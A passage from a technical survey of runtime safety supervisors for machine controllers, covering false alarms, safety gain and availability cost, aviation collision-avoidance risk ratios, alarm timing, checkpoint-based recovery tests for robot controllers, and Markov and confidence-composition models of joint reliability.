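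The harm from a needless action depends on what the fallback does. Littlewood and Rushby's corresponding formula for nuclear shutdown systems gives each channel a separate value for this harm, because one may drop control rods while the other poisons the moderator. For the A340's fuel system, they expect a needless alarm to do little harm, since it would only prompt the pilots to run their standard checks. Needless emergency braking does much more harm, so making the fallback gentler can reduce risk as effectively as making the monitor more reliable.

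### American Airlines Flight 903

Littlewood and Rushby's formula counts needless actions that come from faults in the monitor. A monitor can also act needlessly because it follows its specification, as one did on 12 May 1997 aboard an American Airlines Airbus A300 bound for Miami.

The aircraft levelled off at 16,000 feet with its autothrottle off, though the pilots believed it was holding their speed. The aircraft slowed, stalled and rolled to a bank of 56 degrees. It pitched and rolled for about 34 seconds before the crew regained control at around 13,000 feet. One passenger was seriously hurt.

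During these seconds the pilots lost their main instruments. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why. The computers that draw the cockpit displays check for unreliable data. If the roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees per second, the computer resets and tests itself for several seconds, so that the pilots do not see false readings. On this flight the plane really was rolling that fast, and the readings were accurate, but a white diagonal line replaced them for two or three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

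The reset did not cause the stall. According to the database NTSB Reports (1997), the board's final finding was that the crew were to blame for letting the speed drop and for using the wrong recovery technique, with no mention of the displays. The reset therefore counts as a false alarm, not an induced accident. Although the crew recovered, the reset was not harmless, because it made recovery harder in an accident already under way.

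A proof that the software followed its specification would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby attribute the problem to the rule, which treated an extreme roll rate as a sign of bad data even though the aircraft could really be rolling that fast. They suggest a stricter condition for the reset and a less drastic response. The harm from a reset also depended on when it happened. Losing the displays for three seconds is a nuisance in level flight, but while the sensors are working, a real roll rate above 40 degrees per second is likely only when the aircraft is already in trouble. Most needless resets would therefore happen at the worst time, so an estimate of c₂ based on ordinary flight would be far too low.

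The NTSB asked for new software that would not reset during an upset. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A300 B4–600, B4–600R, and F4–600R* (April 2002) proposed replacing the display computers after an unnamed incident in which all four main displays went blank during violent manoeuvring. The estimated cost was $710 per aircraft.

A supervisor can brake unnecessarily even when its code is correct. For example, it may correctly calculate that the gap is shorter than the stopping distance while the controller is already moving into a free lane. The supervisor is still perfect with respect to false alarms in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, so P_B2 is zero and does not account for this braking. Analysts need a separate term for these interventions, estimated from driving data, just as they need one for controller failures that the rules do not cover.

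### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics that put a supervisor's benefits and costs side by side. They are written for monitors of learned perception, but apply to any supervisor. Each run receives two scores: a safety score S, which falls when something dangerous happens, and a mission score M, which measures how much of its task the machine completes. A subscript 0 marks the machine without the supervisor, a subscript 1 marks it with the supervisor, and S* is the safety score it would get if its learned component never made an error. Averaging over runs drawn from real use,

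- safety gain = E[S₁ − S₀]
- residual hazard = E[S* − S₁]
- availability cost = E[M₀ − M₁]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to E[S* − S₀], the controller's hazard without the supervisor. If the safety score lies between 0 and 1, the safety gain can range from −1 to 1. It is negative when the supervisor causes more harm than it prevents.

For the retrained car, let the safety score be 0 for a trip with an accident and 1 otherwise. Let the mission score be 1 for a trip that the car completes without an accident or an intervention, and 0 otherwise. If the 500 false alarms all fall on different trips and 5% of them cause an accident, the metrics are:

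| | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.0051 | −0.0010 |
| Residual hazard | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| Availability cost | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The residual hazard is almost the same for both versions because it is the accident rate of the complete system. A regulator who saw only that row would have no reason to suspect that version 3 is safer without its supervisor.

Choosing the scores is the difficult part. Guerin and colleagues show how much the choice matters by evaluating the same monitors in two ways. One test used a simulated car with a neural network that detects pedestrians. A monitor stopped the car if the camera image lost contrast or if the detections were inconsistent between frames. In 53 runs with various kinds of image damage, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The other test used 420 aerial images in which a drone had to find a place for an emergency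 landing. A monitor examined each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejected those that appeared to contain a road or building.

| Test | What the score measures | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Errors in single landing zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | not used |
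| Drone | Safety of the final landing place | 0.108 | 0.212 | not used |

The car's monitor dealt with three quarters of the hazard in tests on single images, with little loss of availability. Over whole simulated runs, it prevented half the collisions but cut driving time by 80%. Availability was much worse over whole runs because a run could last 220 frames, and a single alarm in any of them stopped the car for good. The collision figures are based on few events, since only about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor. They also leave out accidents caused by the monitor, because the simulated car stopped instantly and only collisions with the pedestrian lowered its safety score.

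The drone test includes harm caused by the monitor. If the monitor rejects every candidate zone, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is, which may be above a road. Rejecting a good zone can therefore be dangerous, and Guerin and colleagues report that this sometimes made the safety gain negative. The monitor removed about a third of the hazard when they scored the final landing place, compared with 80% when they scored each zone separately. The second method gives a higher figure because it ignores good zones that the monitor rejects.

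### What detection scores leave out

Most research on monitors for neural networks reports detection scores. A common one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A monitor usually gives each input a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, and the curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Ferreira and colleagues describe AUROC as the probability that an invalid input gets a higher suspicion score than a valid one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for one that separates the two groups completely.

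AUROC is useful for comparing detection methods before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it does not depend on how often the controller fails, how often a false alarm causes an accident, or how severe the accidents from failures and false alarms are. If retraining made every kind of controller failure rarer by the same factor, a monitor's AUROC would stay the same even if its safety gain became negative.

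The costs also determine where the threshold should be. Suppose that all recoveries succeed and all accidents are equally severe, and let q again be 5%. Lowering the threshold slightly increases the coverage by Δc and the share of safe trips with a false alarm by Δp. This prevents f × Δc more accidents per trip and causes (1 − f) × Δp × q more, so it improves safety only if

Δc / Δp > q(1 − f) / f.

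Version 1 fails on 1% of trips, so one more percentage point of false alarms must add at least 5 points of coverage. Version 3 fails on 0.4% of trips, so the same increase must add about 12.5 points. The threshold should therefore be higher for a better controller, even if the monitor and its AUROC have not changed.

Some other scores come closer to what a safety engineer needs. Ferreira and colleagues list one, the share of errors caught when the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, which would mean about 500 false alarms in 10,000 trips if each input were a whole trip, but nothing suggests that 5% is the right rate for a particular machine. When errors are much rarer than correct outputs, Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to AUROC, because precision, the share of alarms that are justified, falls as errors become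 rarer. The area under the precision-recall curve still gives every error the same weight.

Guerin and colleagues show that ordinary detection scores are a special case of their metrics. Suppose every missed error reduces safety by one unit and every false alarm reduces availability by one unit. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong outputs then gives the detection coverage, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false alarm rate. These losses are rarely uniform. Reading a 30 speed limit sign as 20 slows the car down a little, but reading a stop sign as a 30 limit may send it through a junction without stopping.

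### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues used the three metrics in 2026 to compare monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing. They tested each of the following monitors separately and in combination:

- A rule-based monitor of operating conditions compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the range of approaches for which the system was designed.
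- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejects pictures with values that were extreme in the training data.
- A feature monitor looks at values inside the network and rejects those unlike the ones that accompanied correct detections in training.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways, and the network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The safety gain is the share of all pictures that the network got wrong and the supervisor rejected, and the availability cost is the share that the network got right but the supervisor still rejected. The last column is the availability cost divided by the safety gain.

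| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Good pictures lost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 3.5 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 1.7 |
| Conditions and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 3.7 |
| Conditions and feature | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 2.7 |
| Image and feature | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 2.8 |
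| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 3.2 |

Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of the network's errors, and all three together caught almost half. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another. The data support this, but they do not show that the monitors make up for each other's weaknesses. If their misses were independent, the three together would miss 49% of errors, and they missed 52%. The difference is about a dozen pictures and may be chance.

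The combination also rejected 39% of the pictures that the network had read correctly. On average, it lost 3.2 good pictures for each error it caught, but the ratio is worse for the last monitor added. Adding the image monitor to the other two raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, which means losing 4.7 good pictures for each further error caught. Adding it therefore makes the landing safer only if losing a good picture is less than about a fifth as dangerous as using a wrong one. A team that applied the net-benefit condition only to the whole set of monitors could accept a monitor that does more harm than good.

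Dario and colleagues also damaged the pictures with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With slight noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of pictures. The image monitor rejected all of those pictures, but also nearly all the ones the network read correctly, which gave it an availability cost of 0.679. With heavy noise, the monitor behaved almost the same way, rejecting everything, but its availability cost fell to 0.184 because the network was right on only 18.4% of pictures. The feature monitor, which had the lowest availability cost on undamaged pictures, caught only 6% of errors in heavy noise.

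Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such damage because it is rare in practice. They consider the monitored system's availability currently too low for safety-critical use. Their figures describe single pictures, and the effect on a landing depends on what the aircraft does next. Skipping one picture in a sequence may do no harm, but breaking off the approach carries its own risks.

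### The risk ratio in aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation engineers measure the balance between prevented and induced accidents with a single number, the risk ratio. Airliners carry a device that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if one gets dangerously close. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) names two such systems that European rules currently require, TCAS II version 7.1 and the newer ACAS Xa/Xo. Here, air traffic control and the pilots together are the controller, and the device is the supervisor.

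The risk ratio is the collision risk with the device divided by the risk without it. Because collisions are rare, analysts simulate large numbers of encounters and usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A ratio of 0.1 means the device removes 90% of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means the device increases it.

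The ratio has two parts. Unresolved risk comes from encounters that would have ended in a collision without the device and still do. Induced risk comes from encounters that would have been safe, but in which following the instruction leads to a collision. With the symbols used earlier,

risk ratio = (1 − c) + aq/f.

The risk ratio is the sum of unresolved risk, which is the miss rate, and induced risk, which is the number of induced accidents divided by the number of accidents without the supervisor. For the retrained car, the ratio is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 with version 1 and 0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25 with version 3. A better controller has fewer accidents without the supervisor, so induced risk grows even if the supervisor causes no more accidents than before.

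It makes sense to limit unresolved and induced risk separately. A device with 0.09 unresolved and 0.01 induced risk has the same ratio as one with 0.02 and 0.08, but the second device causes eight times as many collisions between aircraft that were in no danger. Passengers and regulators may reasonably object more strongly to these collisions than to those the device fails to prevent.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated version 7.1 of TCAS II and its predecessor, 7.0, with these risk ratios:

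| Encounter | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft follow their instructions | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| One aircraft does not follow them | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no such device | 12.45% | 12.29% |

The pilots' response affects the remaining risk far more than the software version does. The remaining risk is six times as high when one crew ignores its instruction as when both comply. The device only detects the danger and advises the pilots, so its coverage depends on them carrying out the recovery. A ratio that assumes full compliance would be too optimistic for an airline whose crews sometimes ignore the instructions.

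Where the new version changed the vertical distance between the aircraft, it increased the distance in 91% of cases and reduced it in the other 9%. Updating a supervisor can therefore lower the overall risk and still make some encounters worse, just as retraining a controller can.

Moving a supervisor's alert threshold reduces either false alarms or unresolved risk at the expense of the other, but a better decision rule can reduce both. In a proposal to amend its rules, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, cites an evaluation comparing ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1. ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%, gave fewer unnecessary alerts, and reversed its own instructions less often.

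A risk ratio also depends on the traffic in the simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that a new American model of encounters gave lower risk ratios than a recent European one, but higher overall rates of near mid-air collisions. The device removed a larger share of the risk in the American model, but more risk remained because the baseline risk was higher. A risk ratio, like coverage, therefore gives a correct accident rate only when multiplied by a baseline rate from the same traffic.

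## Timing, recovery and repeated decisions

A risk ratio describes whole encounters between aircraft, but many test scores for controllers and supervisors describe something much smaller, such as one camera image or one check of a braking rule. A car makes tens of thousands of these checks in an hour. Multiplying a score by the number of checks is not enough to convert it into accidents per hour or per mission, because errors in successive checks may be related, an alarm may come too late to help, and braking changes what the car meets next.

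### From one check to an hour of driving

Suppose a supervisor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm with probability 10⁻⁵ at each check. An hour contains 36,000 checks, so the expected number of false alarms is 0.36 per hour. This holds whether or not the checks are independent, because expected values add. The car brakes needlessly less often than this when several false alarms trigger a single braking event. If all false alarms came in runs of ten, for instance because a metal sign stayed in view for a second, the car would brake needlessly 0.036 times an hour, or about once in 28 hours.

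Misses depend much more strongly on the relation between checks. Suppose that a pedestrian is in view for five checks before it is too late to brake, and that the supervisor misses the pedestrian with probability 0.1 at each one. The chance that it misses all five could be any of these:

| How the misses are related | Probability of missing the hazard |
|---|---|
| Independent at every check | 0.00001 |
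| 1% of hazards invisible throughout, independent misses on the rest | 0.01 |
| Identical at every check | 0.1 |

The miss rate per check is 0.1 in every row. In the middle row, one hazard in a hundred is invisible to the supervisor, and this alone makes the result a thousand times worse than it would be if the checks were independent. Differences between hazards affect repeated checks in the same way that differences in difficulty affect two separately written programs.

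For a rule-based supervisor, the last row is a more sensible starting assumption than the first. Rushby points out that a bug which causes a failure will do so every time similar circumstances recur, so the failure is random only in that those circumstances arise by chance. Five scans of the same pedestrian within half a second are very similar. Random sensor noise may make some of the misses independent, but a rule that ignores low objects will ignore a fallen cyclist in all five scans. Testers can avoid the problem by recording one result per hazard, so that five scans of one pedestrian count as a single success or failure.

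Designers sometimes use repetition deliberately, for example by making the supervisor wait for two alarms in a row before it brakes. This would reduce false alarms from 0.36 to about 0.0000036 per hour if they were independent, but if they came in runs of ten, the number of needless stops would not change. In both cases the car brakes a tenth of a second later when the danger is real.

### Detecting a failure in time

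Coverage was earlier the product of detection coverage and the probability of recovery given detection. The second factor combines two different things, and separating them gives

coverage = P(detected | controller failure) × P(in time | detected) × P(recovered | detected in time).

If a supervisor detects 98% of controller failures, 90% of those detections come in time, and the fallback succeeds in 95% of the cases it receives in time, coverage is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.84. Measuring each factor on the right cases is difficult. For example, a fallback that stops the car in 95% of trials on an empty test track may succeed less often from the car's speed and position when a real alarm occurs.

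Physics determines what counts as "in time". The simulated car described earlier needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has 8 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.57 seconds. Sensing, computing and brake response must all fit into that time. If they take 0.8 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. A test of detection alone would count this as a success. Late braking still makes the collision less severe, so analysts who weight accidents by harm should give it some credit.

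Smoothing the sensor data uses up part of the same margin. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) notes that an estimator that needs the last L samples can reconstruct the state only as it was L − 1 steps earlier. The paper counts this lag as part of the switching delay. If the estimator needs five samples, taken at ten per second, the lag is 0.4 seconds of the available 0.57.

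Overloaded processors cause further delays. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, argue that a single missed computing deadline matters little in steady operation but may matter a great deal during a manoeuvre that needs large, rapid corrections. They therefore specify patterns of deadlines, such as meeting at least m in any k consecutive attempts, or missing no more than m in a row. An average miss rate doesn't distinguish isolated misses from consecutive ones. A supervisor that misses 5% of its deadlines one at a time loses 0.1 seconds each time, but if it misses the same 5% in runs of six, it loses 0.6 seconds per run, more than the whole margin in the example.

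Xu and colleagues measure the effect of missed deadlines on the machine as the largest distance, over a limited period, between its actual path and the path it would have followed if every deadline had been met. That distance also depends on what the machine does when a command is late, which is commonly to repeat the last command or send a zero. If a car is braking, repeating the last command keeps the brakes on, while a zero could release them.

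*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) shows that detecting a fault can do little good if it happens late. In the experiment, a simulated car received faulty high-level commands that led it to skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or use up its fuel budget. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. A monitor that examined only the current state detected the problem in 41% of missions but left the completion rate at 44%, because it often intervened after the mission had gone badly wrong. A monitor that predicted the consequences of each command before the car carried it out detected the problem in 59% of missions and raised the completion rate to 73%.

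The look-ahead monitor detected problems in 18 percentage points more missions than the other monitor, but completion rose by 29 points. Earlier intervention probably explains part of the gain, although each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The look-ahead monitor also used the fallback about five times per mission, compared with about 30 for the other. These results measure mission completion, not accidents. Ordinary collision monitors detected none of the faults because the commands endangered the mission but seldom the car.

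### Restarting from the moment of an alarm

A team could run a new supervisor on old recordings and count its alarms, but the count would not show how the supervised machine would have behaved. If the supervisor raises 30 alarms on a recorded car trip, the first would have made the car brake. The car would then have been in a different place at a different speed, so some of the other 29 alarms might never have occurred. It might also have met hazards that are not in the recording, such as a lorry approaching from behind. The team also could not tell whether the fallback would have worked, because it never ran.

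Researchers can answer these questions in a simulator by returning to the moment of the alarm and trying something else. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this with two learned robot controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Both are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulated robot arms had 220 steps to complete each task. The researchers recorded 1,562 ordinary attempts, of which 262 failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and controller every eight or ten steps.

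They then restored 10,083 of these checkpoints and ran 128,340 new continuations, or branches, from them. In some branches, the controller carried on. In others, the robot first followed a fixed script in which it paused, released the object if its gripper was closed, and drew back before the controller tried again. Small random disturbances to the arm's movements made the branches from one checkpoint differ. Each branch had only the time left in the original attempt, so the script's 20 or 30 steps left the controller less time to try again.

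A checkpoint counts as recoverable if at least one available response succeeds with probability 0.5 or more. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues started with four branches per response and used up to 16 where the result was close to 0.5. They estimated the success probability by the lower quartile of a statistical distribution instead of the raw proportion of successes, so that a few lucky branches would not make a checkpoint count as recoverable. An attempt's recoverability horizon is its latest recoverable checkpoint, if it has one.

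The main test for OpenVLA-OFT used LIBERO-Plus, a set of household-style tasks with altered conditions. Of the 66 failures, 14 had a recoverable checkpoint when the controller could only continue. Adding the scripted recovery raised the number to 34, and the other 32 had none under either response. Among failures with a horizon, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script. In attempts where the robot dropped the object, the horizon for continuing alone came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so the controller often could no longer correct the mistake by the time an onlooker could see it.

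The script did not help everywhere. The table gives the number of failures that each response could have recovered by itself.

| Controller and conditions | Failures | By continuing | By the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened with noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened with more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

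When noise alone had caused the failure, the same controller often succeeded on another attempt, and the fallback script wasted time that the controller could have used. The recovery rate therefore depends on the controller, the fallback and the situation, much as coverage depends on both the controller and the supervisor.

The method depends on restoring the state exactly. The arm's joints followed the recorded path in all 3,000 test replays. In a closer study of 20 failures, the script's chance of success fell and then rose again in eight. An earlier alarm is therefore not always better, since a robot may pass through a position from which the script fails and then reach one from which it works.

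If the controller could only continue, each monitor raised the alarm too late, after the horizon, in more than half of the attempts that had both an alarm and a horizon. But random alarms were also late for about 73% of recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, because the horizon came so early. A late alarm is therefore poor evidence against a monitor unless the monitor is compared with random alarms on the same attempts.

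### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop an attempt and start again. They measured everything in resets, with time priced so that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves the time it would have wasted. Stopping a good attempt costs a reset and a new attempt, which may itself fail. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile if the false alarm rate on successful attempts is below

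f* = p/(1 − p) × d × k × (T − t) / (Δ + C₀).

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, and d is the share of failures that set off an alarm. For the failures that set off an alarm, T is their average length and t is the average step at which the alarm comes. The cost per step is k. C₀ is the expected cost of completing the task without intervening. Δ is the cost of a reset minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have needed. The formula is the net-benefit condition from the previous section with costs in place of accidents.

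One monitor raised an alarm when the robot's hand had stopped making progress. With OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor flagged 87.9% of these failures at step 133 on average. Every failure lasted 220 steps, so each of these alarms saved 87 steps at about 0.00103 resets per step. With Δ = 0.944 and C₀ = 0.297,

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 / 1.241 ≈ 0.010.

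The highest tolerable false-alarm rate for the monitor was 1% of successful attempts. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% rate, and the actual rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14).

Even for an ideal detector, which would flag every failure at step zero, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is 2.8% to 3.3% of successful attempts with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. This limit falls as the controller improves. If OpenVLA-OFT failed in 1% of attempts and its attempts took as long as before, the formula would give a limit of only about 0.2%.

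None of the monitors demonstrably reduced costs on the altered tasks. Five conventional measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation did not favour them over never intervening in any of 15. One reason for the difference is that every failed attempt ran until the time limit. A score that only counted the steps so far separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but only because it used the whole attempt. Restricting the progress monitor to the early part of each attempt reduced its AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

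Sending the alarms to the recovery script, a gentler response than a reset, reduced the extra losses by a factor of between 3 and 13, though not enough to show a net reduction on the altered tasks. A monitor based on the network's internal values did reduce losses in some conditions where the controller failed more often. Its largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of attempts failed.

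RESCUE measures task performance, not accidents. All 262 failures were timeouts, and the simulation did not penalize broken objects or injured people. Its ceiling of 2.0% to 3.3% therefore does not apply to emergency braking, where preventing one accident may justify thousands of needless stops. Its method of restoring checkpoints would still work with a simulator that recorded collisions and their severity, and would then measure both coverage and induced accidents directly.

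### A Markov model of the pair

A team that has measured the parts separately can combine the results in a Markov chain, which is a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. These probabilities depend only on the current state. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, builds such a chain from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network gave each answer for each true type of object. The control software determines what the car does after each answer, so the probability of a transition is the sum of the probabilities of all answers that lead to that movement. Standard software then calculates how likely the car is to meet its safety requirement.

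A small example can include the supervisor too. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one second out of 2,000, and that the confusion matrix shows the network reading 2% of such scenes as clear. Every such error is a controller failure, so the probability of entering the danger state is 0.0005 × 0.02, or 10⁻⁵ per second. Once the car is in danger, the supervisor detects the problem with probability 0.8 in each second. If it misses, there is an even chance of a collision before the next check. The supervisor also triggers the fallback needlessly with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ per second. The transition probabilities are:

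| From | To normal | To danger | To fallback | To accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99997 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| Danger | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fallback | 0.49 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Accident | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let r(s, h) be the probability of an accident within h seconds, starting from state s. It is the average of r(s′, h − 1) over the possible next states s′, weighted by the probabilities in the row for s. From danger, the risk within one second is 0.1. Within two seconds it is

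0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118.

The terms stand for staying in danger, entering the fallback and having an immediate accident, respectively. The risk from a single danger approaches 0.129, so coverage is 0.871. Coverage is higher than the supervisor's detection rate of 0.8 per check because some dangers last long enough for a second check.

Repeating the calculation for 3,600 steps from normal driving gives an accident probability of 0.0061 per hour, compared with 0.035 without the supervisor. False alarms account for almost a quarter of the remaining accidents, because 2% of fallbacks end in an accident whatever triggered them. If fallbacks that begin in real danger ended in an accident 10% of the time, the hourly probability would rise to 0.0086. The model would then need separate fallback states for real dangers and false alarms, because transition probabilities in a Markov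 chain depend only on the current state, not on how the car reached it.

The danger state has a similar problem. In the chain, the supervisor has an independent 80% chance of detecting a danger at every check, but the supervisor may instead detect 80% of dangers immediately and never detect the other 20%. Its detection rate on new dangers would still be 80%. Splitting the danger state into visible and hidden states gives an accident probability of 0.0092 per hour, about 50% higher than in the original model.

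Badithela and colleagues encountered this limitation with real data. They evaluated a network that detects objects in lidar scans from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The network correctly identified 63% of 23,500 labelled pedestrians. The model's resulting probability of meeting the safety requirement was far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ or more that such applications often demand. One reason they give is that their chain does not track objects, whereas a real car that has detected a pedestrian in one scan keeps track of them when the next scan misses them. But treating each scan as an independent chance of detection can also make a model too optimistic, if the network repeatedly misses the same pedestrian.

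The result also depends on what counts as an error. A car has to stop for a group of people even if its network finds only one of them, so counting every missed person as an error is too strict. Counting a scan as correct whenever the network finds any pedestrian at the right distance is too lenient, because that person may be behind the car. Badithela and colleagues divided the surroundings into patches about as wide as a car and checked whether the network detected a pedestrian in each patch. This gave a calculated safety between the values from the other two methods.

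A monitor can account for uncertainty about the model's probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in the same way, as the probability of violating a safety requirement within h steps, but gives each transition a range of probabilities. The monitor cannot see the state directly, so it infers the state from sensor readings and then reports the highest risk possible within those ranges.

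In the car example, suppose tests establish only that the supervisor's detection probability per second lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The accident probability is then between 0.004 and 0.008 per hour, and a cautious assessor would use the higher figure. Even that figure can be too low if the chain lacks an important state: the model with hidden dangers gives 0.0092 with a detection probability of 0.8.

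### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A Markov model predicts average risk before the journey, but the machine can also estimate along the way how likely it is that the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for this called CoCo. Engineers first prove that the machine is safe under certain assumptions, for instance about its starting position and the accuracy of its sensors. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds. Finally, they combine the estimates according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs two assumptions and their monitors give 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is the product, 0.72.

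The estimates have to be calibrated, which means that an assumption holds in 80% of the cases where its monitor reports 0.8. Calibration error is the gap between the reported and the actual share. If the two monitors' largest errors are e₁ and e₂ and their reports have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the average error of the product is at most

max(4e₁e₂, s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂).

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.1, the bound is 0.1125. It requires the two assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence. The combined confidence must also add no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor reports, and knowing the combined confidence must not make the individual reports more variable.

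That bound covers only the assumptions. To extend it to safety, Ruchkin and colleagues add two error terms. One is the probability that a run is safe although the engineers' model could not have produced it. The other is the probability that a run is safe although it violates the assumptions. If each is 0.02, the total error is at most 0.1525. Both terms concern excessive caution, so engineers can omit them if they only want to limit overconfidence.

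Ruchkin and colleagues consider it cautious to treat a proof's assumptions as independent, unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. Whether a shared cause makes the resulting estimate too high depends on how the proof combines the assumptions. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9. If safety needs both, independence gives 0.81, and a shared cause could raise the true probability to 0.9, so the estimate is still cautious. If safety needs only one of them, as with two redundant sensors, independence gives 0.99, but a shared cause could lower the true probability to 0.9.

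They tested the framework on an underpowered car that has to climb a hill in time and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, both simulated and steered by neural networks. These are the average errors in predicting whether a run would be safe:

| Prediction | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
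| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.079 |

The product roughly halved the error for the car but hardly improved on the better of the two monitors for the underwater vehicle. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, did as well as the product or better. But it needs records of both monitors running together, while the product works with monitors that engineers developed separately.

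Errors of this size limit what CoCo can contribute to a reliability figure. The average combined confidence over many runs can differ from the true share of safe runs by as much as the calibration error. With an error of 0.1, this average cannot distinguish one accident in a thousand runs from one in a hundred thousand. CoCo is better suited to deciding when the fallback should take over.

### Bounds over a limited time

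Other methods bound the probability of failure over a fixed period while accounting for the monitor's mistakes. Al-Eryani describes a bound by Kaczmarek (2026) that uses the monitor's measured miss rate, false alarm rate and distribution of detection delays. Such bounds assume that monitor errors are random, so they do not apply if an attacker chooses the monitor's measurements.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound that shows where test data stop being enough. It concerns the moment at which the perception system's error exceeds what the controller can tolerate and the fallback should take over. Provided that the machine has not already failed, the probability that the monitor stays silent at that moment is at most

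δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

δ is the miss rate for which engineers set the alarm threshold, and n is the number of recorded faults they used to set it. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the situations at that moment in real use differ from those in the recordings. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event.

With δ = 0.05, 99 recorded faults and a TV of 0.1, the miss rate is at most 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.16. If a mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of one such fault, the probability of an undetected fault is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per mission. Late or failed recoveries add further risk. Recording ten times as many faults would reduce the miss bound only to about 0.151, because most of it comes from the difference between the recordings and real use. Retraining the controller can increase that difference, since the new controller may put the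 machine in situations that the old recordings do not contain.

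## How much testing the joint figure needs

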